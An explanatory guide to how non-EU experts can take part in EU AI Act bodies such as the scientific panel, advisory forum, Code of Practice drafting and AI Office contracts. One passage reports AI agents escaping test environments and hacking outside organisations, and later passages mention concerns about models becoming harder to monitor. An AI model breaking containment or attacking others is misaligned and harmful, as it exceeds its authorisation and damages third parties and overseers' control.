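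An alert needs the support of a simple majority of members, which is 31 out of 60. Members can start preparing one on their own initiative. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving the complete alert to process it. It must decide whether to demand information from the company, evaluate the model, request corrective measures or close the alert, and the panel cannot force it to act.

Members can also ask a company for information, but only through the Commission. A rapporteur, the member who leads a task, must make the request with the backing of at least a third of the panel (20 members). The rapporteur must show that the task requires the information and that the request goes no further than necessary. If the AI Office agrees, the Commission sends the request to the company. Only the rapporteur and the other members assigned to the task can see the answer, and only for a limited time.

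The Commission can also appoint panel members to evaluate models on its behalf under Article 92 of the AI Act. This is probably the closest a non-EU panel member can get to the technical work of AI Office staff. Before each appointment, the Commission must check that it would not compromise the member's existing panel tasks.

Panel members also help develop evaluation methods and benchmarks, and advise on which models pose systemic risk. National governments can call on them for help with enforcement. Under the July 2026 version of the rules, in Holistic AI's *Article 69*, governments may have to pay for this help at the same rate as the Commission.

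### What has the panel done so far?

The panel became involved in enforcement within about four months of its appointment. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations.

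On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Commissioner Henna Virkkunen about loss-of-control incidents, recursive self-improvement and how well people can monitor what models are doing.

The panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to both companies, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result. Uuk (2026) noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

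On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report that Stanciuc summarised, and could lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales.

This is good evidence that the AI Office uses the panel for serious work. The members' influence is harder to judge, because the Commission has not said which questions came from them. They also seem to have advised the office on its own requests, and the Commission's account of the meetings mentions no qualified alert.

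The panel held its first in-person meeting in Brussels on 23 November, with the option to join online. The AI Office described its first enforcement actions and invited members to suggest topics for future work. Members then discussed where to start in five areas: evaluations, cyber risk, harmful manipulation and other social risks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

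### Pay, workload and confidentiality

A seat on the panel is not a substitute for a job, because the Commission pays members only when it appoints them as rapporteur or contributor for a task the AI Office has requested. Each task can have one rapporteur and two contributors, so most members will earn nothing from a given task. Work that members start themselves, such as an alert, appears to be unpaid.

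I found no published daily rate. The implementing regulation provides for "adequate remuneration" and refers to the Commission's general rules for the amount. The Commission reimburses travel costs, and also living expenses where the panel's secretariat thinks it appropriate, as long as the budget allows.

The expected number of working days is also unclear. Under the call, members are expected to attend meetings regularly, prepare for them and comment on documents. They cannot send a substitute. Candidates could ask the secretariat about the rate and the workload before applying.

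Members sign a declaration of confidentiality and must follow the Commission's rules on classified and sensitive information. The EU treaties' duty of professional secrecy still applies to them after they leave. This could be a drawback for researchers who want to publish on the models the panel examines, because they cannot use what they learn from company documents. The panel's opinions are public, except where publication would reveal business secrets or harm the EU's strategic interests.

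When assigning tasks, the Commission can consider "security concerns" as well as expertise, availability and conflicts of interest. The regulation does not specify whether nationality can be a security concern, and it is unclear how the Commission treats third-country members in practice. They could have a full vote on the panel and still not be given the most sensitive work, such as tasks that involve a company's confidential files.

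## Which other roles can non-EU experts take?

Non-EU experts can do outside evaluation work for the AI Office, or advise it at expert workshops. There was a call for one of these workshops in late November 2026. Two other roles, advisory forum member and Code of Practice chair, are closed for now. The Commission appointed the forum's members this year, for terms that run until mid-2028. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code, including the Canadian Yoshua Bengio, finished their work in July 2025.

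### Who can join the advisory forum?

The advisory forum gives companies, civil society groups and academics a formal way to advise the Commission and the AI Board. It covers the whole AI Act, while the scientific panel focuses on general-purpose AI.

Article 67 of the Act sets up the forum. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026), the main rules are:

- The Commission appoints members from stakeholders with recognised expertise in AI.
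- The membership must balance commercial and non-commercial interests, and small and larger companies within the commercial group.
- Members serve for two years and can renew once.
- The forum must meet at least twice a year and publish an annual report.
- The Commission must consult it when requesting technical standards under the Act.

Five bodies have permanent seats: the EU agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity, and the three European standardisation organisations.

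Article 67 has no citizenship condition or national quotas, so a Canadian who works for a Brussels nonprofit appears to be eligible. It is less clear whether an organisation needs an office in the EU. The call for applications ran from 17 July to 14 September 2025 and was for applicants with AI expertise and a strong track record, according to MLex's *EU seeks AI experts for an advisory forum* (2025). ECTP's *Call for applications to join the Advisory Forum under the AI Act* (2025) described it as open to "experts from organisations with a proven track record in AI-related fields". A researcher without an organisation may therefore have struggled to qualify.

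Members seem to be named people who represent organisations. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, for example, announced that its employee Karolina Iwanska had joined. It is unclear whether the person or the organisation keeps the seat if the person changes jobs.

Both co-chairs work for organisations in the EU. Laura Lázaro Cabrera is at the Brussels office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American nonprofit, and Catarina Nunes Santos is at Starkdata, a Portuguese analytics company. Lázaro Cabrera's role suggests that an international organisation with a European office can take part. Experts whose employer has no such office can check the forum's terms of reference in the Register of Commission Expert Groups, which also lists the members.

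Article 67 does not provide for pay, so candidates' employers would probably have to pay for their time. The European Commission expects members to take an active part in plenary meetings and subgroups and to write opinions and recommendations when the Commission or the AI Board asks.

The Commission received more than 700 applications for seats on the forum and announced 174 members on 1 June 2026. The next call will probably come before their terms end in mid-2028, but fewer seats will be open if some members renew. Until then, the AI Office can invite stakeholders as observers, and the forum can invite outside experts to its meetings. A non-EU specialist could ask a member about being invited.

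### What has the forum done so far?

The forum has met twice, on 19 June and 16 November 2026. At the second meeting, held in Brussels and online, members elected the co-chairs and adopted rules of procedure, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. The AI Office described its enforcement work, and members discussed recent AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. They then split into groups to discuss AI companions or AI agents, on which the office may want advice.

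These subjects are relevant to safety researchers, but it is too early to judge the forum's influence because in November it was still discussing what to work on.

The forum also started late. On 29 April 2026, 30 organisations and five individuals wrote to Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, to complain that seven months had passed since the call closed and that the office had not answered their questions adequately (Statewatch, *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*). They argued that without the forum, groups needed established networks and proximity to Brussels to contribute. That problem would be worse for experts outside Europe.

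The Commission does not seem to have replied publicly, but it announced the members about a month later. ECNL, which coordinated the letter, was only partly satisfied. Its *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) notes that the forum had missed the debates in the first half of the year on prohibited and high-risk AI and on amendments to the Act. It also counts only 36 members from registered nonprofits, about a fifth of the total. The other seats may not all belong to companies, because some members come from academia, but a safety nonprofit that joins the forum should expect to be in a minority.

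### How did non-EU experts come to chair the Code of Practice?

The AI Office chose independent experts to write the Code of Practice, and it did not require them to be EU citizens. Companies can choose to follow the Code to show that their general-purpose AI models comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models.

The office opened a call on 30 July 2024 and gave people until 25 August to apply. The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) set three criteria for chairs and vice-chairs:

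- expertise in the subject of at least one working group
- the ability to do the job, for example experience of running large discussions or combining comments from many people
- independence, with no financial or other interest that could affect their judgement.

The AI Office also considered geographical diversity and gender balance. Chairs were unpaid, and the office expected them to work every week from September 2024 to April 2025, with some intensive periods.

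About 1,000 people and organisations joined the wider drafting process, known as the plenary. Academics, independent experts and research organisations with relevant expertise could join without a presence in the EU. Civil society groups and organisations representing copyright holders needed a presence there, and companies needed existing or planned operations in the EU. Every organisation also had to be in the EU's Transparency Register, a public list of groups that try to influence EU policy.

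The AI Office named 13 chairs and vice-chairs on 30 September 2024. Its announcement, republished by IEU Monitoring (2024), gives a country for each person. Three were from outside the EU:

- Yoshua Bengio of Canada, a Turing Award winner, chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation.
- Nitarshan Rajkumar, also of Canada, was a vice-chair of the same group. He was a doctoral student at Cambridge who had helped to found the UK's AI Safety Institute.
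- Rishi Bommasani of the United States, a researcher at Stanford, was a vice-chair for transparency.

Canadians held two of the three leadership roles in the group on technical safeguards, one of the most important subjects for safety researchers. Some of the ten EU citizens worked outside the EU, including Marietje Schaake and Anka Reuel at Stanford and Marta Ziosi at Oxford.

Rajkumar and Reuel were still doctoral students when the office appointed them. A junior researcher with the right expertise could therefore become a vice-chair, whereas scientific panel members need a doctorate or equivalent experience.

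### What did the chairs do?

The chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text. They worked in four groups, covering transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical risk mitigation, and companies' internal risk management. The process had several steps:

1. The AI Office held a public consultation, which received almost 430 submissions.
2. The chairs used the submissions to write a first draft.
3. Each working group discussed the draft online. Participants could comment during the meeting or in writing within two weeks.
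4. The chairs held separate workshops with the companies that build the models.
5. The chairs revised the draft and repeated the process.

The second draft of the code came out on 19 December 2024 and the third on 11 March 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission received the final version on 10 July, about three months later than planned. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), counted 40 measures in it, covering transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

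Chairs had more influence than most outside advisers. *Pivotal moment for EU AI regulation* (Zenner and Kutterer, 2024), an opinion piece published before the appointments, called them the "de facto pen holders". Their control was limited, since member states followed the drafting and companies had extra meetings with them. The Commission and the AI Board also had to assess the Code, and found it adequate. But as a chair, a non-EU expert could help decide what companies must do to follow the Code, while ordinary participants could only comment.

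### Did anyone object to the non-EU chairs?

The non-EU chairs don't seem to have faced a public campaign like the one against the American economist Fiona Scott Morton in 2023. The complaints were about the selection process.

A week before the AI Office announced the names, three members of the European Parliament (Axel Voss, Svenja Hahn and Kim van Sparrentak) asked the Commission how it was choosing the chairs and how they could produce a good Code in the time available. *European Commission appoints 13 experts to draft AI Code* (Kroet, 2024) reported that the Commission had not answered when it made the announcement. Parltrack's *3 Written questions of Svenja HAHN* lists a later question about the appointments, dated 5 December 2024.

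Kutterer and Zenner, who works for Voss, had argued for international chairs. They wanted strong EU representation, but pointed out that many leading AI safety experts were based outside the EU. They also thought well-known foreign experts would give the Code more legitimacy and make non-EU companies more willing to accept it.

The chairs' appointments may have avoided controversy because of the role as much as the people. The chairs wrote a voluntary code, had no power to investigate or fine companies, and left when the code was finished. These conditions would not apply to an AI Office investigator, so the appointments are weak evidence that politicians would accept a non-EU citizen in that job.

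### Will there be new chairs?

No chair positions are currently open. When the Code came out, the AI Office told participants that the working groups had officially ended, according to CEPIC's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The companies that signed the Code now discuss it in a Signatory Taskforce, which had met four times by autumn 2026.

The Commission will have to update the Code at some point because AI is changing quickly. It is unclear whether it will appoint outside chairs again or has started planning for them. According to the European Parliament, the AI Office used working groups of experts for a second code, on labelling AI-generated content. The Office so far seems willing to repeat the method, but companies have already signed that code too.

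The experience can lead to other roles. Bengio and Markus Anderljung, a Swedish vice-chair of the group on companies' internal risk management, now sit on the scientific panel.

### Can non-EU organisations win AI Office contracts?

Non-EU organisations can take part in some AI Office contracts. The office pays contractors to help it assess risks from general-purpose AI models, and its largest known safety tender went partly to organisations from the United States and the United Kingdom.

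The tender was worth €9 million and bids were due by 25 August 2025, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025). The money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology. The tender had six parts, known as lots:

| Lot | Subject |
|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks |
| 2 | Cyberattacks |
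| 3 | Loss of control |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation |
| 5 | Risks to society |
| 6 | Software and methods for testing AI agents |

The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice describes similar tasks across the first five lots. Contractors run workshops with the AI Office to work out how a model could cause harm and what level of risk should trigger concern. They then build private tests for the Commission, adapt public ones and write a standard procedure for reporting the results. The office can also order red teaming, or uplift studies that measure how much a model helps someone do something dangerous. Contractors regularly brief the office on new models and incidents.

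FAR.AI, an American safety nonprofit, leads the consortium that won Lot 1. The other members are SecureBio, an American organisation that works on biological threats, and SaferAI, a French nonprofit. The subcontractors are Nemesys Insights, Equistamp and GovAI, a British research organisation. The work will last three years, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). FAR.AI will also do red teaming as a subcontractor on Lot 4. It is unclear who leads the other lots.

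This work is close to what the AI Office's own technical staff do. SecureBio, for example, will add its Virology Capabilities Test to the Commission's assessments, build new tests for biological threats and compare AI systems with human experts. It already had a similar contract with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to SecureBio (2026), and the Commission evidently did not treat this as a reason to exclude it.

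The tender notice does not specify who could bid, and FAR.AI may have signed the contract through a European entity. Eligibility under EU procurement rules also normally depends on where a bidder is established, so a Californian nonprofit cannot assume that it could bid alone. Joining a consortium with an EU partner, or working as a subcontractor, is probably safer for other organisations.

The citizenship rule for Commission staff does not apply to a contractor's employees. A contract could still include security conditions, particularly for work on biological or nuclear weapons, so applicants should ask the employer about any such conditions.

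The tender is closed, but the winners may need staff until about early 2029. For a non-EU researcher, a job with one of them may be the most direct way to do paid technical work for the AI Office. There may not be many such jobs. If the €9 million were divided equally between six three-year lots, each would receive about €500,000 a year, and six organisations share Lot 1.

### What are the requirements for external evaluators?

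Researchers can also evaluate models for the companies that build them. The AI Act requires companies to evaluate models that pose systemic risk, and the Code of Practice explains when they should involve independent external evaluators. The company chooses and pays the evaluator, but the AI Office has to decide whether the results are credible.

The office is developing a scoring system for this purpose that covers qualifications and independence. Evaluators should know the relevant field, such as biology or cybersecurity, and how to test models. They should also be free from the company's managerial, financial or operational influence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

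Financial independence is difficult to define, because an evaluator that earns most of its income from one AI company has a reason to please that company. Experts from 19 organisations discussed the proposal with the AI Office on 15 July 2026, and some suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence. The office published a report in October but said its views could still change.

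Neither the published summary of the requirements nor the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the July workshop mentions citizenship. The workshop was open to individuals and organisations, with selection based on experience of high-quality evaluations, a record of influential work on AI governance, or both. The call did not offer payment.

A paid testing contract with an AI company would probably keep an evaluator off the scientific panel while it lasts.

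The Commission can appoint experts from outside the panel to evaluate models under Article 92, so a non-EU expert without a seat could be eligible in principle. The AI Office has said that the requirements it discussed in July are not meant to cover these appointments, so meeting those requirements would not automatically qualify someone.

### Which workshop is open now?

On 27 November 2026 the AI Office invited experts to an online workshop that it will hold in January 2027 on embedded evaluations. In an embedded evaluation, independent evaluators get access similar to that of a company's employees over an extended period. They can examine internal models, systems and documents, and talk to staff.

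Applicants must send a proposal on how to conduct these evaluations, and the office will use the proposals to choose participants. The European Commission's *Call for participants* particularly welcomes people who have done embedded evaluations, will do so soon or have published proposals about them. It suggests questions such as:

- What qualifications should evaluators have, and how should confidential work count towards their record?
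- Should they see training data, internal-only models and records of incidents?
- How long should they stay, and should individual evaluators rotate?
- When can a company delay or redact their findings?

A proposal does not have to answer all of these questions and can raise others. The office will combine the submissions into one document that selected participants can comment on before the workshop.

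The call's description of who should apply covers expertise but not citizenship. The call also recommends work by two British organisations, Apollo Research and GovAI, which suggests that the AI Office wants ideas from outside the EU.

The call for the July workshop was open for only nine days, so applicants should check the deadline immediately. They can also ask about the AI Office's Network of Evaluators, although it is unclear whether the network accepts new members between workshops. People and organisations could join when they attended workshops in December 2024 and April 2025, and members had a shorter application for the July workshop. According to the European Commission, more than 70 organisations attended the December workshop.
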